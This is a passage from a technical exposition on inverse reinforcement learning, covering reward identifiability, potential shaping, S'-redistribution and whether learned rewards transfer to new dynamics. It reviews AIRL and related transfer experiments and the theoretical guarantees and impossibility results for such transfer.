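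This is a valid counterexample for rewards over state-action pairs, but the second theorem is also stated for rewards over transitions. If the same reward is stored by transition, it still works after the swap, as in the earlier example with L and R. By the potential-shaping theorem, r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is disentangled for all dynamics with the same discount factor. This reward depends on the next state whenever Φ is not constant, so the second theorem is false as stated.

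If the true reward depends only on the state, a state-action reward that reproduces its soft-optimal behaviour under all dynamics cannot depend on the action. Those dynamics include ones in which actions have no effect on the next state. There, a soft-optimal agent with the true reward takes all actions equally often, and a state-action reward can reproduce this only if it gives every action in a state the same reward.

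Rewards over full transitions are still a poor default. Skalse and colleagues prove that S'-redistribution allows a reward that fits the source environment to have any expected value wherever the target's dynamics differ.

### The price of leaving out actions

A state-only reward cannot express penalties for effort, energy use or anything else that depends on the action. Suppose a driver can reach the same street at the same moment by accelerating gently or fiercely, and the extra fuel used by accelerating fiercely lowers the reward by 1. With α = 1, a soft-optimal driver accelerates gently 2.7 times as often as fiercely. Under any state-only reward, the two actions would have equal Q-values, so the driver would choose them equally often.

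In this case the data at least expose the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy π exactly when some function v satisfies

α[log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)]v(s') for every s and a,

where the sum is over next states. In the town with three manoeuvres, this gives 200 equations for 100 unknowns, so a policy shaped by fuel costs will usually violate some of them. If no exact solution exists, they suggest taking the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense. The resulting reward still depends on the action, but as little as possible by that measure.

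An action penalty does more harm when a state-only reward can explain the resulting behavior. Suppose the left action leads to X and the right action to Y, from either state. The driver doesn't care about X or Y, but turning left carries a penalty of 1. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the driver turns right 2.7 times as often as left, and a state-only reward explains this perfectly by making Y worth about 1.11 more than X. Because the dynamics are deterministic and the states are linked, this is the only state-only reward that fits, up to a constant. If the effects of the two actions are then swapped, the learner turns left at every step to stay in Y and incurs the penalty each time, for a total loss of 10. The exact condition guarantees a unique answer only among state-only rewards, and the true reward depends on the action.

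Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment doesn't change. In tests from 2017, Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL algorithm scored 892 on a simulated running robot with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, though the gap was much smaller on their other three tasks.

Adding the last action to the state would let a state-only reward penalize effort again, though one step late. But this can bring the ambiguity back. If each state records the whole last transition, two states are linked only when their recorded transitions began in the same original state. That leaves at least one free number per original state, as many as for a state-action reward.

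### Rewards over pairs of states

A reward over the current and next state, R(s,s'), can penalize crossing a toll bridge or reward distance covered, but it can't penalize effort that isn't reflected in either state. Because it depends on the state actually reached, any potential-based shaping in it still leaves the optimal policies unchanged when actions have different effects.

Redistribution is also easier to detect here, because a change to R(s,s') applies to every action that can cause the move from s to s'. The change is undetectable only if it preserves the expected reward of all these actions. If the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions in each state equals the number of possible next states, the reward is identified up to shaping. It then transfers to any target that has the same discount factor and only moves that occur in the source, even if the states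 are not linked.

The false rewards of 2 for a clear main road and −3 for a jammed one went unnoticed earlier because the driver had only one way of taking that road. If the driver could also leave early and find it clear 95 per cent of the time, the learned reward for leaving early would average 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 1.75 instead of the true 1, and the driver's choices would contradict it.

The drawback is that R(s,s') is unreliable for moves that are possible only in the target. If there is a new bridge there, the reward for crossing it depends on the algorithm's defaults, whereas a state-only reward already has a value for the far bank.

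### A few chosen features

Another option is to describe the reward by a short list of features, such as fuel burnt, tolls paid and arrival at the office, and learn only a weight for each. This can include penalties for actions while leaving little room for shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rank test for this case with two experts and notes that fewer features make the reward easier to identify.

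With a single soft-optimal expert, the weights are determined up to a constant shift of the reward unless some other combination of the features equals shaping averaged over the source dynamics. In the town with 300 state-action pairs, shaping spans 100 dimensions, so a handful of features will normally not combine to produce it. But a designer can include shaping by accident. A feature for "metres closer to the office" is almost exactly a shaping term, and the demonstrations will provide little evidence about how to divide the credit between making progress and arriving. A short list also has the same weakness as a state-only reward, since the algorithm will attribute the effects of any missing motive to the features on the list.

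### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists have long dealt with the same ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) traces this *anchor-action* normalisation to John Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement, which sets the reward of one action to zero. The anchor action can also vary by state, or the designer can fix the average reward over all actions instead.

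The assumption supplies exactly one equation per state, which is what the expert's policy leaves missing. If the anchor action a† has known reward g(s), the expert's value function must be

v = (I − γP_{a†})⁻¹(g − α log π(a†|·)).

The inverse exists for any γ below 1, so the method needs no links between states and allows every other action to have its own reward. Its weakness is that any choice of g fits the demonstrations perfectly, so data from one environment can never show that an anchor is wrong, though they can rule out a state-only reward.

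If the anchor's true reward is c(s) instead of g(s), the learned reward contains shaping with the potential

Φ = (I − γP_{a†})⁻¹(c − g).

This is the total discounted reward that the assumption leaves out when the agent always takes the anchor action. It is harmless if c − g is the same in every state. In medicine that is unlikely, because setting the reward for "no treatment" to zero gives a dying patient the same reward as a healthy one. The potential then includes the untreated patient's entire prognosis, and the error appears when the reward is used in a hospital where treatments work differently. As a remedy, Hao and colleagues mention setting the baseline from historical outcomes under standard care.

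Even a correct anchor needs enough data. Hao and colleagues used "no treatment" as the anchor in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight actions, and compared two versions of their estimator on 2,500 source episodes. Both versions computed the reward from estimated source values, which were about equally accurate when averaged over the recorded data. For the no-treatment action, however, the squared error of these values was 489 in the first version and 122 in the second. Every recovered reward is a difference from that baseline, and the squared error of the rewards was 18.6 in the first version and 4.8 in the second. A good anchor is therefore an action that the expert takes often and whose reward the designer knows.

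## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its transfer experiments

A robot's designer rarely has the transition matrices needed to check whether a state-only reward is identifiable. Fu and colleagues built adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn such rewards without those matrices, using only recorded expert trajectories and an environment, usually a simulator, in which to train a policy. Their 2017 experiments tested the learned rewards under new dynamics, and several later groups have repeated the tests with mixed results.

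### The discriminator

AIRL trains a learner's policy π together with a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The discriminator has a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function of the step and π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking that action, which the algorithm already knows. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts with its current policy and records the trajectories.
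2. Logistic regression adjusts f so that D rises on the expert's steps and falls on the learner's.
3. The algorithm gives each of the learner's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy for that reward.

Substituting the formula for D turns the reward into f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus with α = 1, as a soft-optimal expert would.

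Suppose the expert goes straight at a junction 60 per cent of the time and turns left 20 per cent of the time, while the learner does each 40 per cent of the time. If both reach the junction equally often, the best discriminator has D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6 for going straight and D = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 for turning left. The rewards are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, so the learner starts to turn left less often. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half and the reward is zero at every step. But f still equals ln 0.6 for going straight and ln 0.2 for turning left, because only those values make exp(f) equal to π(a|s).

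These logarithms are the expert's soft advantages for α = 1. An unrestricted f therefore becomes the source advantage, and using it as a reward only reproduces the expert's policy.

### Separating the reward from the value function

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into a state-only reward g and a shaping term with potential h:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Both are learned functions, and the discriminator trains them together. In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward r, the soft advantage of moving from s to s' is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the soft value function. At the optimum f equals this advantage, and collecting the terms that depend on s gives

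g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side does not depend on s', so V − h is constant if links connect all the states. Writing h = V + k and substituting gives g = r + (1 − γ)k. So g is the true reward plus a constant, and h is the value function plus a constant.

The learner then trains from scratch in the target environment with g as its reward, without h. In theory it could keep all of f, because shaping based on the actual next state doesn't change which policies are optimal, even under new dynamics. But h reflects which states were worth reaching in the source environment, so it could steer early exploration into a new wall.

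All this assumes that training reaches its optimum. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, criticise the original justification of AIRL, which treats each discriminator update as a step towards the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. They show that the two updates agree only when the policy already matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. Before that point, the best discriminator satisfies

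exp(f) = π(a|s) μ_E(s,a)/μ_π(s,a),

where μ_E and μ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. This f changes whenever the learner does. If the learner spends too long in a side street, f penalises that street, and the penalty fades once the learner stops going there. A new learner that starts with the final reward may then never receive the penalty. Fu and colleagues had noticed that rewards "forget" earlier signals in this way. They trained the discriminator on the learner's samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

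### GAIL and GAN-GCL

AIRL is most closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Like AIRL, GAIL alternates between training a discriminator and improving a policy, but its discriminator is an ordinary classifier whose formula does not include π(a|s). When the learner matches the expert, the classifier outputs one half for every state and action, and there is no f to extract. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so the policy is GAIL's only useful output.

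The formula for D comes from another 2016 proposal, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues call GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). GAN-GCL applies the formula to whole trajectories, comparing exp(f) for a complete drive with the probability that the learner would produce it. Small differences multiply over a trajectory, so if the learner's probability for each of 100 actions is 10 per cent too high, its probability for the trajectory is too high by a factor of almost 14,000. Fu and colleagues implemented GAN-GCL, apparently for the first time, and found that the discriminator overfitted and was of little use for training the policy, even when the dynamics did not change.

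### The 2017 experiments

The smallest test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the learned reward still led to the optimal policy under a newly drawn transition matrix. This result goes beyond the proof, which covers only deterministic dynamics. With a state-action reward, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function, the entangled reward described earlier as transferring poorly.

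In the *shifting maze*, a point mass has to reach a goal behind a wall, going around it on the left in the source maze and on the right in the target. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently in the target. The other methods sent the agent along the old path, which was now blocked. The copied GAIL policy scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. For comparison, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) reports scores of about −7.4 for agents trained on the true reward in both mazes.

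The hardest test changed the robot instead of its surroundings. In the source, a simulated four-legged "ant" runs forwards. In the target, two of its front legs are shorter and almost powerless, so it needs a new gait. According to Arnob, the setting that converts actions into joint torque is 1 for these legs and 150 for the others. With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn until it faced forwards and then crawl on its hind legs, and it scored 130.3. The copied GAIL policy scored −58.8, and an ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL therefore closed only about half the gap between the copied policy and training on the true reward.

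Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to the new dynamics. On a standard ant task without transfer, state-only AIRL scored 1,089 and the state-action version 1,239, while the expert scored 1,538. On Half-Cheetah, the running robot mentioned earlier, the state-only version scored less than half as much as the state-action version. A designer who expects the dynamics to stay the same therefore has good reason to prefer the state-action reward.

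The network sizes also complicate the comparison. AIRL's g was a linear function of the state variables, while GAIL and GAN-GCL used two-layer networks in their discriminators. A linear function can capture little detail of a gait, which may have helped it transfer. But the restriction to states mattered too, since AIRL with a state-action reward also failed to move the disabled ant forwards.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

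The earliest follow-up, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by Qureshi, Boots and Yip, reported much better transfer. It adds an incentive for *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The researchers disabled an ant's front two legs and trained new policies on the learned reward. In all five trials, these policies scored almost as well as an expert.

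*oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to actions that last several time steps, used plain AIRL as a baseline on two other modified ants. AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long.

Arnob tried to make AIRL more efficient by using soft actor-critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm, which reuses data from earlier policies. The original experiments used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is *on-policy* and learns only from the current policy's data. Arnob's version imitated experts well and solved the shifting maze, though its maze results varied widely between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suspects that the proportions of Fu and colleagues' ant happened to suit their method. Another possible cause is that Arnob's learner started in the target environment with its old policy instead of from scratch, and Arnob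 notes that this policy explored little. In the maze, starting episodes from random points along an expert's path improved the scores and made them more consistent.

Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to work even in the source environment. They reimplemented it with SAC and a state-only discriminator, and after extensive tuning it still earned at most 19 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated robots. It earned nothing on the ordinary ant. Their transfer comparison therefore uses the original AIRL score of 130.3 and is not a replication of it. Their figure for the copied GAIL policy, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze, not the ant.

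Their own algorithm, f-IRL, adjusts a state-only reward until a soft-optimal learner visits each state as often as the expert does. It needs no potential h. The learner trains on the current reward before each update, and the final reward is meant to be usable for training a new learner from scratch. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1. An older method, maximum-entropy IRL, did slightly better at 145.5. It raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the learner and lowers it in states the learner visits more often.

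| What the disabled ant received | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, trained with SAC | 1,089 | Arnob |
| True reward, trained with TRPO | 315.5 | Fu and colleagues |
| Maximum-entropy IRL reward, state-only | 145.5 | Ni and colleagues |
| f-IRL reward, state-only | 141.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −43.4 | Fu and colleagues |
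| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −44.8 | Fu and colleagues |
| Copied GAIL policy | −58.8 | Fu and colleagues |

Three quite different ways of learning a state-only reward scored between 130 and 146, which suggests that restricting the reward to states matters more for transfer than adversarial training does. The restriction is not enough by itself, though, because GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward.

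The early results also look less impressive beside Arnob's score for the true reward. If both groups scored the task the same way, TRPO's 315.5 was far from the best possible score, and AIRL's 130.3 is only 12 per cent of what SAC achieved with the true reward. A low score in the target environment can come from a bad reward or from a learner that failed to optimise a good one.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They learned rewards in the source with either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and then trained new policies in the target with either one. Their five tests were the shifting maze, two transfers to a more complicated maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best, and came close to SAC's score with the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned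 with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy, which fits Arnob's failure on the ant and Ni and colleagues' trouble with AIRL.

Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that off-policy algorithms weight old data by the ratio between the new and old policies' action probabilities, which makes the updates noisy. But the SAC update that Arnob writes out contains no such ratio. The discriminator may be a likelier source of trouble. Its formula contains the current policy's π(a|s), but in Arnob's version the learner's samples are stored data from many earlier policies. Even when the current policy matches the expert, the stored samples do not, so the best f is no longer the expert's advantage. Fu and colleagues' use of 20 past iterations has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

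### Random outcomes

AIRL's split of f relies on each action leading to a single next state. When outcomes are random, the advantage contains the average value of the next state, but f contains only the value of the state that followed. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

The estimate can be inaccurate enough to distort the learned reward. Suppose an action leads to X, worth 10, or to Y, worth 0, with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The average discounted value is 4.5. If h is the true value function, f is 4.5 too high after X and 4.5 too low after Y. Even when the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator then has D = 0.989 after X and 0.011 after Y. The outcome doesn't depend on whether the expert or the learner acted, so half of these confident judgements are wrong. Logistic regression penalises confident mistakes heavily,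 so training flattens h, and g changes to compensate. The true reward and value function are therefore not the discriminator's best fit.

*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, which Zhan, Wang and colleagues presented at a conference on learning and control in June 2026, replaces the single sample with an average:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')|s,a] − φ(s).

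The algorithm computes the expectation using a model of the dynamics that it learns during training. In the example, f now contains 4.5 whether the agent ends up in X or Y, so it can equal the advantage exactly. The model also generates artificial trajectories, so the learner needs less practice in the real environment.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each step. The gains were largest when demonstrations were scarce. With ten expert trajectories, a two-legged walker scored 2,509 with the new method, 1,171 with AIRL and 1,263 with GAIL, although AIRL and GAIL had ten times as many practice steps. On Half-Cheetah, the scores were 889, 464 and 369, respectively. With 1,000 trajectories, AIRL's score on the walker rose to 3,051 and the new method's to 3,498, slightly below the 3,531 scored by Kostrikov and colleagues'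 Discriminator-Actor-Critic.

The researchers also tested the method on two Atari games with built-in randomness. After 400,000 steps, it scored 14,400 in BattleZone, compared with 1,200 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 22,300 for the expert. In Space Invaders, the corresponding scores were 323, 148 and 446.

These comparisons change several things at once, since the new method also uses artificial data and a different policy algorithm. One further test, on a hopping robot with 1,000 trajectories, used the averaged shaping without artificial data. The method scored 2,695, compared with 2,007 for Discriminator-Actor-Critic and 2,744 for AIRL, which trained for longer. On this robot, the averaging helped the learner reach a score similar to AIRL's with less training, but not a higher one.

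The method also depends on a good model. On Half-Cheetah without noise it reached 6,510, about half the expert's 13,499 and well below Discriminator-Actor-Critic's 10,102, and Zhan and colleagues blame errors in the learned dynamics. They prove that the error in the reward is at most

γ|S|εR_max/(1 − γ),

where ε bounds the total variation distance between the true and learned dynamics and R_max is the largest possible reward. This shrinks to zero as the model improves, but it is too loose to say much about a particular model. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of 990 times the largest reward. In their experiments, larger networks modelled the dynamics better and led to higher returns, with most of the improvement coming from the first few increases in size.

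None of these experiments tests the reward under new dynamics, and the formula gives little reason to expect successful transfer. Because R may depend on the action, setting φ to zero and R to the source advantage fits the expert perfectly. Averaging removes the bias from random outcomes but not the original ambiguity. Combining averaging with a state-only R would address both problems. At the optimum, R would then equal the true state-only reward up to a constant if the source dynamics meet Cao and colleagues' exact rank condition.

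## When transfer cannot be guaranteed

Better training cannot help if the demonstrations contain too little information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues devised a way to check for this that does not depend on the algorithm. They treat the data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, such as the soft-optimal policy for that reward in the source city. They treat the intended use as a second function g, such as the set of optimal policies for that reward in the target city. Unlimited data reveal f(R) exactly, but the learner still has to pick one of the many rewards that would have produced the same data. The data source is therefore sufficient for the use only if

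f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

A Q-function contains the reward for each action only as an average over next states, so S'-redistribution does not change it. Anything computed from the Q-function, including the behaviour of optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts, therefore lacks information about how the reward varies with the next state. Further calculation cannot recover this information, even from the exact Q-value of every action.

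### Any value at all in the target

Suppose an action leads to a clear road or a jam with equal odds in the source, and the driver values both outcomes at 1. A learned reward of x for the clear road and 2 − x for the jam averages 0.5x + 0.5(2 − x) = 1, so it fits the driver's behaviour for every x. In the target, the road is clear with probability 0.9, and the average becomes

0.9x + 0.1(2 − x) = 0.8x + 0.2.

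The average equals the true value of 1 only if x = 1. It is 9 if x = 11 and −7 if x = −9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any table of numbers L(s,a), some reward fits the source perfectly and has an average of exactly L(s,a) in the target for every state-action pair whose dynamics differ. The proof solves two linear equations for each such pair, one fixing the average under the source probabilities and the other under the target probabilities. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions both sum to 1 and so can't be multiples of each other. If the dynamics differ for every pair, setting L to 1 for the actions of any chosen policy and to 0 for all others makes that policy optimal in the target under a reward that explains the expert perfectly.

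Skalse and Abate later restated the result in terms of policies. If S'-redistribution leaves the data unchanged and the dynamics differ for even one state-action pair, some rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies in the target environment. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. For every true reward, some pairs of rewards that fit the data are at a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

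Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source, the ground is slippery, so the action "right" moves the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. The other three actions slip similarly. In the target, every move goes straight. Suppose the true reward is 1 for any step that goes right, −1 for any step that goes left and 0 otherwise. Another reward gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. In the source, both rewards average 1 for "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". But in the target, a learner optimizing the second reward moves left forever, for a true return of −10 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9. Both rewards depend only on the current and next state, so leaving out the action doesn't prevent this failure. Each state has eight possible next states, and the average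 rewards of four actions are not enough to determine a separate reward for each.

The theorem also applies when the target closely resembles the source. With odds of 0.51 and 0.49, the average in the road example is 0.02x + 0.98, which still takes every possible value as x varies. But the false rewards have to be more extreme. An average of −7 now requires x = −399 and a reward of 401 for the jam.

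Other kinds of data, such as a person's comparisons of trajectory fragments, can avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the source, provided that the fragments can be any length and the person's errors follow the Boltzmann rule. The person reacts to what actually happened, so comparing a clear drive with a jammed one would expose a false x. The result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, because their frequency shows how much better one fragment is than another. The comparisons also don't constrain the rewards of transitions that are impossible in the source.

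### A different discount factor

Skalse and Abate's theorem about a changed discount factor, which the detour example illustrated, parallels this result but involves potential shaping instead of S'-redistribution.

Potential shaping allows less freedom than S'-redistribution, because a single potential per state determines all the errors, whereas S'-redistribution can set the error for each action separately. But potential shaping is harder for a designer to rule out. In a deterministic source environment, a reward table indexed by state and action can store any shaping term exactly, so leaving the next state out of the reward does not help when the discount factor changes.

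### What remains in state-action rewards

Restricting the reward to depend only on state and action, not on the next state, removes most of the ambiguity that can prevent transfer to new dynamics. In the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, a reward over full transitions has 30,000 entries. A soft-optimal driver's policy supplies 200 independent numbers, which leaves 29,800 dimensions undetermined. S'-redistribution accounts for 29,700 of these. The restriction removes all 29,700, and the transfer theorem then no longer applies. The other 100 dimensions come from shaping averaged over the source dynamics. This shaping caused the failure when L and R swapped effects.

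In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study how this leftover ambiguity affects transfer. Their expert maximises a state-action reward with a regulariser that, like entropy, keeps the probability of every action above zero, and may also have to keep expected costs, such as fuel, within limits. They prove that if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, and only then, every reward that fits the expert leads to the same behaviour under all dynamics in some neighbourhood of the source, however small, and under all settings of the limits. A single expert's demonstrations never determine the reward up to a constant if the environment has more than one state and the designer places no restriction on R(s,a).

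In a 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate the condition for any *full-dimensional* set of dynamics, one that contains some transition law and every other law whose probabilities are sufficiently close to its own.

The proof uses two transition laws whose only shared harmless reward changes are constants. A simple example has two states, home and office, with γ = 0.9. Under the first law, action A keeps the agent at home and action B moves it from home to the office. The second law swaps the effects of A and B. Under both laws, the agent can never leave the office. We can subtract a constant so that the office has a potential of 0. A potential of Φ₁ at home then changes the rewards for A and B by −0.1Φ₁ and −Φ₁ under the first law, and a potential of Φ₂ changes them by −Φ₂ and −0.1Φ₂ under the second. These changes match only if Φ₂ = 0.1Φ₁ and Φ₁ = 0.1Φ₂, so both potentials must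 be zero. The argument extends to a line of any number of states. Mixing a small amount of each law into the source dynamics gives two laws that keep this property and are as close to the source as we like.

Limits on the expert's behaviour can leave even more of the reward undetermined. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, the expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most 75 per cent of the time. Without the limit, and with α = 1, the expert would take it 88 per cent of the time. An algorithm that ignores the limit infers a reward difference of only ln 3 (about 1.1), so its learner still takes the better action 75 per cent of the time after the limit is removed. If the algorithm accounts for the limit, any difference of about 1.1 or more is consistent with the expert's behaviour.

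Transfer can be guaranteed when the reward is built from a short list of features, if the list includes everything the expert cares about and the features cannot express averaged shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when costs are limited, the features must also be unable to reproduce those costs. Without such limits, state-only rewards that meet Cao and colleagues' rank condition also transfer, because they are determined up to a constant.

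### How much the exact results demand

A full-dimensional set includes changes to every transition in the environment, but real changes are often more limited. Suppose only one junction changes, and it always leads to one of the same four streets. Shaping then does no harm if its potential is the same in all four streets, whatever the new odds of reaching each one. In the town with 100 states, at least 97 of the 100 dimensions of shaping are therefore harmless, even though the reward is far from determined up to a constant.

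The condition also counts a tiny change in behaviour as a failure. In the example where L and R swapped effects, a strictly optimal learner still chose correctly when the shaping term in its reward used less than half of V\* as its potential. With an entropy bonus, the same shaping would change the action probabilities, so the reward would not transfer exactly.

The condition is stricter than necessary for rewards over full transitions, because shaping written as a function of the transition is harmless under all dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their proof does not carry over directly to such rewards. Skalse and Abate give two rewards that differ by more than shaping and rescaling but rank all policies in the same order under every transition law. Both are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first reward gives 1 for staying in the state and 0.5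 for moving to a second state, and the second reward gives the reverse. Under either reward, the best policy takes this action most often, with earlier uses counting for more. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards agree in this way.

Bounding the reward also weakens the impossibility, because a bound can guarantee a small loss when the dynamics are similar, even though it doesn't guarantee the right policy. Suppose we know that all rewards in the road example lie between −3 and 5. With target odds of 0.51 and 0.49, the learned average must then lie between 0.92 and 1.08. If a side street is worth 0.95, the learner may still take it by mistake, but it loses only 0.05. With target odds of 0.9 and 0.1, the same bound allows any average from −2.2 to 4.2. In general, S'-redistribution can shift an action's average reward by at most the total variation distance between the source and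 target probabilities, multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest changes it makes to the rewards. Even an error of 0.08 can reverse the ranking of options that differ by less than that.

### Worst cases and likely cases

All these results require every reward consistent with the data to transfer, but an algorithm returns only one. Its bias toward certain rewards helps only if the true reward happens to match. In the road example, an algorithm biased toward small rewards would choose x = 1, which is correct for a driver who doesn't mind jams. But if the driver's true reward is 2 for a clear road and 0 for a jam, the action's true average in the target is 1.8, and the algorithm still estimates it as 1.

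Skalse and Abate argue that restricting the algorithm and the true reward to the same set of rewards can meaningfully change their results, while assumptions about only one of them do not. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with probability 95 per cent, the algorithm picks from that set whenever a member fits the data, and all members that fit the same data have the same optimal policies in the target. Then the learned reward transfers with a probability of at least 95 per cent. They suggest sets of simple or sparse rewards but leave it to future work to establish which sets would qualify.

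Sparsity alone does not guarantee that a reward transfers to new dynamics. Skalse and Abate note that no two rewards that are non-zero for only one transition differ by potential shaping, so their theorem about the discount factor no longer applies to such rewards. Even so, in the road example, a reward of 2 for the clear road alone and a reward of 2 for the jam alone both average 1 in the source, but they average 1.8 and 0.2 in the target.

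## How similar or how varied the dynamics must be

The impossibility results so far concern exact transfer. If a small loss is acceptable, positive guarantees are possible when the experts are soft-optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove two such guarantees for *ε-transferable* rewards, whose target regret, including the entropy bonus, is at most ε under every transition law in a set. One expert is enough when the target's dynamics are close to the source's. Two experts are enough for any target if their environments are sufficiently different. Both results use angles to measure closeness.

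### Angles between two sets of dynamics

A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The shaping terms for one transition law form a subspace with one dimension per state. The rewards that explain a soft-optimal expert's complete policy form a parallel copy of that subspace, passing through the true reward. A second environment has its own shaping subspace, which is usually tilted relative to the first.

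*Principal angles* measure the tilt between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those used for the earlier angles, and there is one angle per state. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, θ₂, is zero only if the two environments share some other harmless change to the reward. The last and largest angle, θ_max, measures how far apart the subspaces are where they differ most. A standard matrix decomposition computes all the angles from the two transition laws.

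In the earlier home-and-office example, the second law swaps the actions for staying at home and moving to the office. If we ignore constants, the space of rewards has three dimensions and each law's shaping subspace is a line in it. At γ = 0.9 the two lines are almost perpendicular, crossing at about 82 degrees.

A large change in the probabilities doesn't always tilt the subspace. Suppose that every action leads home with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another. All the principal angles are zero, because the change is the same for every state and action and so alters each shaping term only by a constant. A reward learned in one environment transfers perfectly to the other, but observing an expert in the second environment adds no information about the reward beyond what an expert in the first provides.

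### One expert and a nearby target

Let ε̂ be the return that the expert's policy loses in the source when we score it with the learned reward. It is zero if the learned reward fits the expert perfectly. Let D be the largest distance between any two rewards that the designer allows. The theorem for a single expert is

target regret ≤ (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max},

where θ_max compares the source with the target. The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the environment. A small σ means that large differences in reward may barely show in the expert's behaviour.

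The proof has three steps. First, the learned reward equals the true reward plus some source shaping, up to an error of at most √(2ε̂/σ), which is small when ε̂ is small. Second, the source shaping may not be valid shaping in the target, but if it has length D, its component outside the target's shaping subspace has length at most D sin θ_max. Third, an error of length ℓ outside that subspace lowers the return by at most ℓ²/(2η).

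The square in the last step is an advantage of soft-optimal learners. Their action probabilities change smoothly with the reward, and a small change in the policy near the optimum adds very little regret, so halving a small angle reduces the second term to about a quarter. This is compatible with the impossibility of exact transfer from one expert, because some regret may remain however close the target is. If ε̂ is zero, that regret shrinks to zero as the angle does.

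To relate the angle to the probabilities themselves, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) × ‖P − P'‖,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ‖P − P'‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the difference between the two transition laws can stretch a vector. In the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, the first two factors come to about 52 at γ = 0.9. A sine never exceeds 1, so the bound says nothing unless the norm is below about 0.02. Sending a single manoeuvre at one junction to a different street already gives a norm of about 1.4.

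Even the exact angle can overstate the effect of a local change. After that one diversion, at least 99 of the 100 principal angles are still zero, but the theorem uses the largest. The theorem also assumes the worst possible direction for the shaping in the learned reward.

Angles matter less if a designer already knows the reward of an anchor action. Hao and colleagues use such an anchor to determine the shaping, so their guarantee for a known target depends on coverage rather than similar dynamics. The source data must contain enough examples of the states and actions that the best target policy visits.

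### Two experts and any target

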